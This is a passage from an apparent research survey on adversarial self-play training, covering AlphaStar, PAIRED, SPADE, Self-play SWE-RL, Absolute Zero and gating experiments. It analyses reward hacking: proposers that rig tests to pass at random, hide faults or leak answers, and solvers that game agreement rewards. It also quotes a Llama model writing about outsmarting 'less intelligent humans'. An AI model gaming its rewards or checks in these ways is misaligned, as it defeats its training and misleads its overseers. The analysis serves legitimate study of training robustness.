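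*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, used a league of agents to fill such gaps. The main agents train to beat everyone in the league, including their own past versions. Other agents, the main exploiters, earn reward only for beating the main agents. An exploiter doesn't need to be good at StarCraft in general, so it can specialise in one odd strategy that works. Saved copies of the exploiters join the league, and the main agents lose reward until they learn to beat these copies. A third group of agents looks for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

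The adversary that beat KataGo had the same job as a main exploiter. The difference is that KataGo never got to train against it.

AlphaStar's league produced a player that reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's public ladder, but KataGo was also very strong and still exploitable. The AlphaStar paper's smaller comparison runs are more relevant to exploitability. Plain self-play produced highly rated agents that did worse against some of their own past versions, and adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger. Czempin and Gleave tested exploitability more directly in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They found that a new adversary needed longer training to beat agents trained against a varied population, though only in two simple simulated games.

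Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both list opponent populations as a promising remedy for Go, but neither group tried a full league. The nine-round defence came closest, with only mildly encouraging results. It used one attacker at a time, almost always with some form of ring, and it started from a program that had already finished most of its training. A league that ran many different exploiters from the beginning might do better, but it would need a lot of computing, since finding the attacks in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

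Since then, no one appears to have published a top-level Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the KataGo attack as an example of how vulnerable trained agents can be. It also describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training an adversary. If a method like this worked on Go, it would be practical for defenders to train against many more kinds of attack than the nine-round defence covered.

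## Adversaries that build the training tasks

The adversaries that beat KataGo had to play Go under rules they couldn't change. A proposer has more freedom because it builds the tasks the learner trains on. It might lay out a maze, write a game or break a working program. Researchers hope the proposer will keep producing tasks the learner can't yet do, so that nobody has to write thousands of them by hand.

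The proposer's reward matters a great deal because it determines which tasks the learner practises. Unlike a Go opponent, which plays Go whatever its reward, a proposer with a poorly designed reward can fill all of training with tasks that teach the learner nothing.

### What to pay the proposer for

The obvious scheme is minimax training, a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to maximise a score that the proposer tries to minimise. But the surest way to make a learner fail is to set an impossible task. A proposer that builds mazes, for example, can wall off the goal, which leaves the learner with nothing to learn from.

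In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw this happen with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary could twist the robot's joints, and the researchers gradually raised its strength over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

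They proposed paying for regret instead, so that the proposer earns only what the learner could have scored but didn't. An impossible maze has no regret, because nobody could have done better, and neither does a maze the learner has mastered. The difficulty is that the best achievable score is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent on the same mazes:

proposer's reward = second agent's score − learner's score

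The second agent earns the same reward as the proposer, and the learner earns the negative of it. If the proposer walls off the goal, the second agent and the learner both score zero, and the proposer earns no reward.

A scheme without a second agent takes less compute. If the learner solves a task even once in several attempts, the task must be possible. The proposer's reward can therefore be one minus the learner's solve rate, or zero if the learner never solves the task.

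This invented example has four pass-or-fail tasks, where p is the learner's solve rate. The last row shows learnability, a measure from later work.

| | Impossible | Hard | Medium | Trivial | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's solve rate, p | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | |
| Second agent's solve rate | 0% | 30% | 90% | 100% | |
| Paying for failure: 1 − p | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | Impossible |
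| True regret: best possible score − p | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | Hard |
| Estimated regret: second agent's score − p | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | Medium |
| 1 − p, but nothing if never solved | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | Hard |
| Learnability: p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 | Medium |

Only the first scheme favours the impossible task. Because the best possible score on any solvable pass-or-fail task is 1, the solve-rate scheme gives the same numbers as true regret except when a task is possible but the learner never solves it. True regret is then at its maximum, while the solve-rate scheme gives no reward.

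### PAIRED's mazes

In the maze experiments, PAIRED's proposer placed the learner, then the goal, then the walls, one block at a time. Its mazes started out simple and became more complex as the agents improved. Dennis and colleagues suggest this is because the second agent does best on easy mazes when agents score more for finishing quickly, so the proposer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the learner can't.

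The learners were tested on hand-designed mazes held out from training. In the Labyrinth maze, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax training and none for training on random layouts. In Maze, which was harder, PAIRED learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none. Most methods did well on simpler layouts. The minimax runs used the same setup without the second agent, so PAIRED's better results seem to come from the change in reward.

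These are low success rates in a very simple world, and the result is nearly six years old. It matters mainly because it established regret as the standard target for this kind of training. The paper also proved that the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret if none of the three agents can gain by changing alone and the proposer and second agent are jointly doing as well as they can, but training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

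### When estimated regret misleads

PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. In the table, the hard task has a true regret of 0.90 but an estimated regret of only 0.20, because the second agent is nearly as bad at it as the learner. If both agents always fail at a solvable task, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible task, so the proposer gets no reward for setting it.

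Many later methods dropped both the second agent and the trained proposer. They generate tasks at random, estimate the learner's regret on each, and train more on the tasks with the highest estimates. One popular estimate is the best score the learner has ever had on a task minus the score it predicts for itself. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates against a robot's actual success rate on 2,500 levels of a simulated navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved.

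The popular estimate was slightly correlated with success, so it tended to pick levels the robot could already do. A second estimate was a little better, but so noisy that it ranked many mastered levels alongside useful ones. The robot sees very little of its surroundings, and the researchers think this makes it misjudge how well it will do, producing errors that look like regret.

Their replacement was learnability, p(1 − p), which is the learner's chance of success multiplied by its room for improvement. It is highest for tasks the learner solves half the time. They ran the current learner on thousands of random levels, kept the most learnable ones, and trained on a mix of these and new random levels. This did better than the regret-based methods in all four test worlds, especially on the levels where each learner was weakest. However, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed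 mazes in a standard test world.

Regret itself worked as a way to choose levels. When the researchers ranked only solvable levels by 1 − p, which is close to ranking by true regret, the robot did as well as it did with learnability. Without the solvability filter, the same ranking picked impossible levels, as expected from the table, so it did badly.

Rutherford and colleagues didn't test PAIRED's second agent, so their result doesn't directly count against it. They also didn't train a proposer. Adding a trained one would probably make a bad estimate worse, because the proposer would get more reward by finding levels where the learner's predictions were wrong.

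Even true regret can reward useless tasks. Suppose a maze ends in two identical doors with the goal behind one of them, and a wrong choice ends the game. The best route for that particular maze goes straight to the correct door. The learner can't tell the doors apart, so it fails half the time however long it trains, and its regret stays at 0.5. Learnability has the same problem, because it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time.

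PAIRED should in principle avoid this, since the second agent would have to guess too. But to reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compared the second agent's best attempt with the learner's average. Over several attempts, the second agent will usually guess right at least once, so the coin toss would produce regret again.

### A model that writes whole environments

A maze-building proposer can't change what counts as reaching the goal. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lacks that protection. Its proposer, called the designer, is a language model that writes each environment as a Python program, including what the solver sees, how the environment responds, and when to give a reward. The same model then plays the solver, and training in both roles updates its weights. The designer could write a game that nobody can win, or one that rewards any answer.

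SPADE estimates regret without a second agent. For each environment, the designer writes a hint of a few sentences, which is supposed to give the key idea but not the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the gap in average score is the estimate of regret. In one game, the hint raised the solver's average score from 0.30 to 0.65.

Regret is the smaller part of the designer's reward, despite the paper's emphasis on it:

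designer's reward = 0.4 · (regret, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.6 · (difficulty score)

The difficulty score is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint, and falls steadily outside that range. If the hint makes the solver do worse, the regret term counts as zero.

The regret and difficulty terms each give a low score to some bad games that the other scores highly. A game that can be won only with a secret password, which the hint gives away, has high regret but a poor difficulty score, because the solver never wins without the hint. A coin toss gets the full difficulty score but has no regret on average, because no hint can predict the toss. Its total reward would still be 0.6, so the reward alone isn't enough to exclude such games.

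The rest depends on the designer's instructions and a gate that then checks whether each game is valid Python and runs. Under the instructions, a random guess at a one-question puzzle should succeed less than 1% of the time, and the program must compute the answer from the puzzle. In longer games, random play should usually lose.

SPADE also trains on office-style tasks, in which a simulated user gives a series of instructions and the solver carries them out by calling software tools. For these tasks, a program also runs every success test under several random starting conditions, and a language model checks that some tool can satisfy each test. The designer's instructions include warnings about specific faults, such as a stock check that passes before the solver has done anything.

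These checks are better at catching broken environments than exploitable ones. A game can run without errors and still be winnable by a trick unrelated to the intended skill. The difficulty score discourages games that the solver always wins or always loses, but it doesn't measure how the solver wins.

The hints are another weak point, because the designer writes them. Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of SPADE, regret is zero once neither role can gain by changing its strategy alone. But the proof assumes that a hint always brings the solver up to the best achievable score and that the designer does not choose hints strategically. The first assumption clearly failed in practice. With the two smaller models, measured regret was negative for long stretches, meaning that the hints made the solver do worse. Those models improved anyway, which suggests that the difficulty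 score accounted for much of the improvement.

The paper compares SPADE with two kinds of training on fixed environments. One used games that the same starting model wrote in advance, and the other used RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The scores below are averages over eight held-out tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles, for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

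| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fixed games written by the model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE came out ahead at every model size, so its designer was producing useful tasks. But about four-fifths of the largest model's gain came from the four sets of reasoning puzzles, which most resemble the training games. Scores on those puzzles rose by 6 to 18 points. Science questions rose by 5.4 points and coding by 4.1, while competition mathematics rose by only about 1. SPADE's training still transferred more broadly than the hide-and-seek agents' training did.

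On the tool-use tests, the largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on the benchmark most like the generated environments, and by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others. The rival systems' scores on these tests come from other papers, with different training data and budgets, so these results are weaker evidence about whether the adaptive designer caused the gains.

The paper's comparison runs are more useful for that question. All of them used the largest model and the game environments.

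| Version of SPADE | Average on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Full version | 58.3 |
| Designer rewarded for unusual solver scores instead of regret and difficulty | 55.9 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed games written in advance by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| No memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

The two runs without memory differ only in whether the designer was trained, and their scores are nearly 13 points apart. When the designer wasn't trained, the model finished well below its starting score. This is the paper's best evidence that rewarding the designer matters, but it comes from only one training curve per version. The researchers also picked each version's best checkpoint using the same eight tests, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

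The designer based each game on a newly sampled source document, drawn from web pages and textbooks on mathematics and science. Without these documents, it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and its games were about as varied as 4 distinct games per 100, compared with 68 in the full version. None of the rewards in the first table would prevent this repetition, because each copy of the maze could have a good solve rate. As minor supporting evidence, the paper cites a 2026 blog post by Hamish Ivison, who found that a proposer without outside material settled on a handful of similar programs. When he rewarded variety directly, the proposer learned to exploit that reward too.

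### Planting bugs in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer less freedom. Their method, developed mainly at Meta, starts from real software projects. One 32-billion-parameter coding model plays both an injector, which puts a bug into a project, and a solver, which repairs it.

The injector explores the project and works out how to run its tests. It then removes some code, or undoes an old improvement, so that some tests fail. Finally, it deletes or weakens those tests to hide the damage. The solver receives the broken project along with the changes that would restore the tests, which specify what the repaired code has to do. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

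A bug has to get through a strict gate before the solver sees it:

- The test files must come from the original project, and the original code must pass a minimum number of tests.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests must hide at least some of those failures.
- Restoring any one of the changed files must fix at least one failing test. This stops the injector from padding a small bug with irrelevant changes.

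The system also guards against exploits by the solver. It restores the original test files before scoring, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also erases the project's version history, where the solver could otherwise look up the correct code.

The injector's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the gate
- −0.8 if the solver fixes it every time or never
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solve rate

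For valid bugs, this is the solve-rate scheme from the first table multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order. The shift only sets how much worse an invalid bug scores than a valid one with a bad solve rate.

However, the solve rate is estimated from only eight attempts. A solver with a 10% chance of fixing a bug will fail all eight times in 43% of cases, and the injector then gets the penalty for an unsolvable bug. On the scale of the first table, this cuts the average reward for the hard task from 0.90 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 for the medium task. Wei and colleagues put the best target solve rate at around 20%.

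The model's score on held-out problems rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. The paper gives a standard error of around 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, too small to explain the gain there. The model also stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests from human sources. The held-out problems come as written descriptions, which the self-play model never saw in training, so its gains don't come merely from getting used to the format.

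But adversarial pressure may not have contributed much. The researchers also tried giving the injector +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, ignoring the solve rate, and the results were almost as good. The researchers suggest that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard, and that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste training time but do no other harm.

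The injector's instructions made more difference. When told only to introduce bugs, the injector made superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing that with undoing past changes worked best. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier runs, did worse than training both roles, so a fresh supply of bugs also helped. Training only the injector made the model worse at repairs.

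This may be consistent with SPADE, where training the designer mattered a lot. The simpler reward still trained the injector to make valid bugs, whereas the designer in SPADE's worst run got no training. In both projects, teaching the proposer to make usable tasks may matter more than getting the difficulty exactly right.

### How a clever proposer could win

Wei and colleagues also describe theoretical strategies by which a sufficiently capable injector could earn the maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing. The only collapse they report seeing is the one into one-line bugs.

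The simplest exploit is again the coin toss. If the injector can change the tests, it can write one that passes at random 20% of the time, which gives it the ideal solve rate whatever the solver does. Banning randomness wouldn't be enough, because the test could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only if the number fell in a certain range. Each different repair would then get its own fixed but effectively random result. If the original code has to pass, the test can make an exception for it.

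The gate limits the injector to test files from the original project, but the injector still writes the script that runs them and the program that reads the results, so something similar may still be possible. Even if the injector controlled none of these, it could hide a random failure in the software and scramble the rest of the code so much that the solver could never find the failure, and the solver's best response would be to leave the code unchanged.

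Regret based on hints would help with the random test, because no hint can predict the result. It wouldn't necessarily help with the scrambled code, because a hint giving the fault's location could help the solver a great deal, and the injector would then earn high regret only for hiding the fault well.

A proposer can also get stuck on one narrow kind of task without rigging anything. Suppose it sets only long multiplication. As the solver improves, the proposer keeps the solve rate at its target by making the numbers longer. Every problem is valid, but the solver practises only multiplication. SPADE's repeated maze is a real example of similar narrowing. Proposers that write theorems can also produce valid but useless tasks.

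As remedies, Wei and colleagues suggest basing tasks on large and varied real material, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and limiting how much self-play it gets. The limit is meant to keep the proposer from becoming too skilled at the self-play game, whereas in games like Go the aim is to explore the rules as fully as possible.

They also think that even an extremely capable injector may not find these strategies if it doesn't understand its training setup. That may not be much protection, because the injector can already read in the prompt for removing code that its bugs will help train a bug-fixing AI, although the prompt doesn't mention solve rates. The main runs lasted only 150 training steps, so they are weak evidence about what a stronger model would discover with more time.

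## A model that writes and solves its own Python problems

The bug injector in the last case controlled part of the process that decided whether a repair had worked. A proposer has fewer ways to rig a task if it writes only the question and something else supplies the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to short Python programs. One language model writes a program, the Python interpreter runs it, and the same model then has to work out by reasoning what the program does. The researchers gave the model no problems to learn from except one function that returns its input.

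### Three tasks from one program

Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out whichever part is missing. For example, a program might take a number n and add the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1, so an input of 5 gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input 5, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output 10, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
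- **Induction:** the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short message from the proposer, and writes the program. Its program must also work on pairs it hasn't seen, so it can't pass by listing the examples.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's solve rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. This is one of the solve-rate schemes compared in the last section. The penalty is 1 for a badly formatted answer or a proposal that fails the gate.

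The gate admits a program only if it runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output on two runs. The last check is meant to exclude programs with random results, but it misses some. A program that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time still passes this check 82% of the time.

### What the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they used in training. The scores below are averages before and after training.

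| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The mathematics gains are surprising because the training contained only Python tasks. The best 7-billion-parameter model also scored 1.8 points higher than the strongest competing model of its size, which had been trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

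Some of this improvement probably comes from ability that the models already had but couldn't easily show. Absolute Zero brought the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B to an overall score of 46.8, while the "instruct" version, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7 on the same tests. That is impressive for a method that uses no human-written problems, but it doesn't show that self-play reached anything that ordinary training couldn't.

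One paper, *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reports a serious failure. Absolute Zero, run as a comparison for the paper's own system, lowered the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 56.3 to 46.7. The 46.7 is doubtful because four of the six scores behind it are identical to those for a larger model in the same table, which may be a copying error.

The contest between proposer and solver seems to have contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, without rewarding the proposer, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison on the Coder version. The full method averaged 56.9 on coding tests and 47.7 on mathematics over three runs, compared with 55.0 and 48.0 for a single run that trained only the solver. CompassPlay's own scheme rewards the proposer for tasks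 that change the solver in roughly the way that 32 solved mathematics problems would. It scored 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on mathematics, though the mathematics result varied a lot from run to run.

### Warning signs

Some of the programs contained variables that gave away the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, performance on the self-play tasks dropped, and they decided to keep them. They suggest that the proposer couldn't adapt to an edit made after it had written the program, and that a solver may still reason usefully when it can see the answer. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the solver had been reading the leaked answers.

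The reward lets the proposer benefit from some leaks. The proposer earns nothing from a leak that the solver uses every time, because the solve rate is then 100%, but it earns nearly the maximum from one that turns an impossible task into one the solver occasionally gets right. Removing the programs' comments also hurt performance badly, and the researchers think the comments may have carried hints from the proposer to the solver. These hints could be good teaching, or they could let the model, which plays both roles, make its own test easier. The gains on held-out tests suggest that at least some of the learning was real.

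Other signs were milder. When the researchers tried to make the tasks harder by asking for programs that built on earlier ones, the model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result. In another trial, they showed the proposer mainly recent programs as examples and saw what looked like the start of a collapse. Wei and colleagues describe a proposer that sticks to one kind of task and keeps making it longer, and say this could also happen in Absolute Zero.

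While reasoning about a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment", and it is the most quoted oddity. The researchers take it as a reason for human oversight. The episode is weak evidence about the reward, since nothing suggests that such text raised the score.

### Paying for agreement instead of accuracy

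In Absolute Zero, the interpreter both determines which programs become tasks and checks the answers. Controlled experiments from May 2026 separated these two functions by switching each off in turn.

When nobody marks a solver's answers, the usual substitute reward is self-consistency. The solver attempts the same problem many times, and in the simplest version each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is attractive because it works on problems with no known answer.

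It also rewards errors. With an input of 5, the program above returns 10, but a solver that doesn't account for the program stopping before n will add the 5 and get 15. In this invented example, the solver makes 16 attempts at each stage of training.

| Stage | Answers of 10 (right) | Answers of 15 (wrong) | Accuracy | Average reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 10 | 38% | 0.63 |
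| Later | 2 | 14 | 13% | 0.88 |
| End | 0 | 16 | 0% | 1.00 |

The wrong answer starts out more common, so training makes it more common still. By the end, all 16 answers are wrong but earn full reward. Training then can't correct the solver, because every answer earns the same reward and none has a positive advantage.

If ten of the first 16 answers had been right, the same process would have led to 100% accuracy. Rewarding agreement amplifies whichever answer is already most common, which is useful when a model is usually right but inconsistent. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) used majority votes where answers couldn't be checked. After self-play, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% and 60.0% on two test sets, compared with 82.6% and 55.3% for a version rewarded only for correct formatting.

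### With and without the gate

The May 2026 experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver and included only the deduction task. The researchers could base either role's reward on accuracy, checked by running the program, or on agreement among the solver's answers. They could also switch the gate on or off. As in Absolute Zero, the gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

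Python complicates the experiments because the model has already seen a lot of it, outputs can be ambiguous, and programs can behave differently from run to run. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments in a small artificial language with 15 operators and expressions such as MAX(x, ADD(y, 3)). The language was new to the model, and a valid expression always evaluates to exactly one whole number. To pass the gate for this language, an expression had to give a value for all 25 combinations of whole numbers x and y from −2 to 2, which ruled out expressions that divide by zero for any of those combinations.

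| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language (about 53% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | On | Learns | Rises to about 60% |
| Agreement | Agreement | On | Stable | Rises to about 60% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Off | Collapses | Stays near 53% |
| Agreement | Accuracy | Off | Collapses | Stays near 53% |
| Accuracy | Agreement | Off | Collapses | Falls below 53% |
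| Agreement | Agreement | Off | Collapses | Falls to 18% |

In Python, every combination of rewards failed without the gate. When the gate was on, training was stable even if the solver received no feedback on whether its answers were correct.

That failure seems to arise in two ways. In one, a solver rewarded for agreement games the metric by drifting towards answers that match each other but not the truth, as in the invented example.

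A solver rewarded for accuracy can't do that, but it can still train on tasks that have no stable answer. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns a random digit. Any digit the solver names will match about one time in ten, and each lucky match reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. A proposer rewarded for difficulty has an incentive to write more of these programs, just as a bug injector could earn reward from a test that passes at random. Solvers rewarded for accuracy didn't collapse in the artificial language, where results can't be random or ambiguous, which supports this account.

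Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, Python training collapsed faster with a proposer whose reward depended on real accuracy than with one whose reward depended on agreement. The researchers attribute this to the proposer's access to the truth, which leads it to concentrate on clean tasks, where a false consensus forms fastest. The solver's answers to a messy program scatter, so each update pushes in a different direction, but its answers to a clean one quickly converge, and training reinforces the shared answer even if it is wrong.

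This explanation is probably incomplete. With the gate on, the solver trained only on valid programs, and rewarding it for agreement did no harm. The faster collapse may also be specific to Python, since the lowest score reported in the artificial language, 18%, came from the run that rewarded both roles for agreement.

### A gate that leaks

Real gates make mistakes, so the researchers also built gates that admitted every valid program and let each invalid one through with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They tracked the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training, its accuracy on held-out problems like the training ones, and its accuracy on a broader mixture of problems.

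The training gap changed first. At a leak rate of 5%, it grew from 0.16 to 0.44, meaning that the solver's answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right. Held-out accuracy on similar problems fell only slightly, from 67.4% with no leak to 66.8% at a leak rate of 5% and 65.1% at 20%.

At a leak rate of 40%, the solver could no longer do the task it was training on, scoring only 0.4%. But it scored 32.9% on the broader mixture, slightly above the 31.3% it started with. The mixture score fell below its starting level only at a leak rate of 70%. Someone tracking only the mixture score would have missed the failure on the training task, because the mixture included easier and unrelated problems that the solver could still do.

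Teams that can check a sample of answers can use the training gap as an early warning with little effort. But the warning is sensitive. A run with a 5% leak would have triggered it and still finished with almost normal accuracy.

The researchers compare this with a theoretical result for fixed sets of tasks, which predicts that learning should not collapse as long as a checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones. Every leak rate below 100% meets that condition, so the collapse at 40% came much earlier than the theory predicts. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which bad programs enter the training pool and lead the proposer to write more bad programs.

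In another run, the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak, to see whether an established model could tolerate it. By step 500 the model scored 48.1% on problems like the training ones, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict gate. This is surprising, because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no damage. The most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between runs. If so, the exact thresholds of 5%, 40% and 70% are not very reliable, although the order in which the measures failed is more believable.

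### Is the gate what matters?

The researchers conclude that the gate, not the reward, is the limiting factor in whether self-play stays stable. They think the field has put too much effort into better rewards and too little into controlling which tasks enter training.

The Python results are good evidence for this, but the results in the artificial language are a problem for it. With the gate off, the outcome in that language depended on the solver's reward. Both solvers rewarded for accuracy held steady, while both rewarded for agreement got worse. The researchers reply that the language can't produce ambiguous results, so its interpreter already does the gate's job. But if that were the full explanation, the solvers rewarded for agreement should have held steady too.

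More likely, the reward determines how much harm a bad task can do. An expression that divides by zero has no correct numerical answer, so a solver rewarded for accuracy scores the same on every attempt and learns nothing from it. A solver rewarded for agreement can still earn a perfect reward by settling on some number, which trains it to make answers up. If so, a strict gate on tasks matters most when the reward is weak.

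The gate also depends on the model's accuracy. It checks that a program has an answer but doesn't give the solver that answer, so rewarding agreement can only have worked because the most common answer was usually right. On harder problems, where most attempts share the same mistake, rewarding agreement would reinforce the mistake even if every program were valid. These experiments can't show how soon that would happen, since they used one fairly small model and two tasks of the same form, in which the solver predicts the output of a short piece of code.

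Although the strict gate kept training stable, the model stopped improving at about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by replaying old tasks. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool, because most were the wrong difficulty. The gate wasn't the cause, since letting in some invalid programs didn't enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed. The researchers suggest occasionally bringing in tasks from outside, a role the source documents played in SPADE.

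Peng and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a different filter, a language model that scores each proposed problem for quality. The proposer gets no credit for difficulty if the score is too low. Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 69.5% between about steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. Over roughly the same run, the pool of approved problems grew from 1,136 to 20,532. They suspect that the solver was specialising in its own curriculum. Their filter is much looser than a Python interpreter, so this doesn't refute the claim about strict gates, but it does show that a growing supply of approved problems doesn't mean training is going well.

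### Other ways to pay only for valid problems

Absolute Zero can use a Python interpreter to check that its problems are valid. Proposers that write questions in ordinary language need another test, and several systems have built one into the proposer's reward.

| System | When a problem counts as valid | What the proposer earns for a valid problem |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The program runs and gives the same output twice | 1 − solve rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds |
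| Search Self-play | The solver can answer when given the proposer's documents | 1 − solve rate |
| SAGE | The proposer solves its own problem | A reward if the solver fails |
| PasoDoble | The solver matches the proposer's answer more than 20% of the time, and the question isn't too repetitive | 1.1 − solve rate, plus a small bonus for novelty |

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, train a model to write and answer questions that require searching the web. They point out that a plain zero-sum version is "easily hacked", because the proposer can win every time with a question whose stated answer is wrong. To catch such questions, they give the solver the proposer's own search results. If the solver still can't find the answer, the question is probably faulty. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a separate verifier for this check,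 and counts the solver's failures towards the proposer's reward only after the verifier has accepted both the problem and its reference solution.

*SAGE*, which is unrelated to Peng and colleagues' system of the same name, makes the proposer answer its own problem. The proposer earns a reward only if it is right and the solver is wrong, so it gets nothing for an impossible problem. If the two are equally able and make independent mistakes, the average reward is p(1 − p), where p is each one's chance of getting the problem right. This is the learnability measure from the last section, so coin-toss programs also earn high rewards here unless a separate check excludes them. The interpreter determines the right answer in SAGE's coding game, and a language model does so in its mathematics game.

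SAGE also reports the strongest evidence that the contest itself helps. Removing the opponent while still checking answers by execution cut the improvement by 40% to 70%. The effect was much smaller in Absolute Zero, where removing the proposer's reward reduced the 7-point gain by 1.4 points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two comparisons remove different things and SAGE's models are smaller, at 1 to 4 billion parameters.

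Of the four methods, PasoDoble has the loosest check on answers. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train two separate copies of a small model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads a passage of mathematical text, then writes a question and its answer. No program or outside model checks the answer during training. Instead, the method treats the answer as probably wrong if the solver almost never reaches it.

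The 20% threshold filters out wrong answers reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to check samples of the proposer's answers. It agreed with only 31% of those at or below the threshold, compared with 73% of those used to train the solver. The solver was therefore still training on wrong answers about a quarter of the time. Among the questions that pass, the proposer also gets the highest reward for those just above the threshold, where wrong answers are probably most common. And because the proposer and solver started from the same model, they are likely to share some mistakes, which the threshold can't detect.

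PasoDoble's models improved anyway. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 35.3 to 51.2, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rose from 26.8 to 38.3, though the smallest model's barely changed. Freezing the proposer lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model.

However, one comparison run makes these gains harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the solver by coin toss, and only when its answer was in the right format. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still rose from 24.6 at the start of reinforcement learning to 32.2. That is more than half of its gain with the original reward, though it had no information about which answers were right.

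## Theorem proving with self-written conjectures

A Python interpreter can confirm that a program gives the same output twice, but not that a general mathematical claim is true. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, can confirm such a claim if someone supplies a proof. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an invalid proof earns no reward, however convincing it looks.

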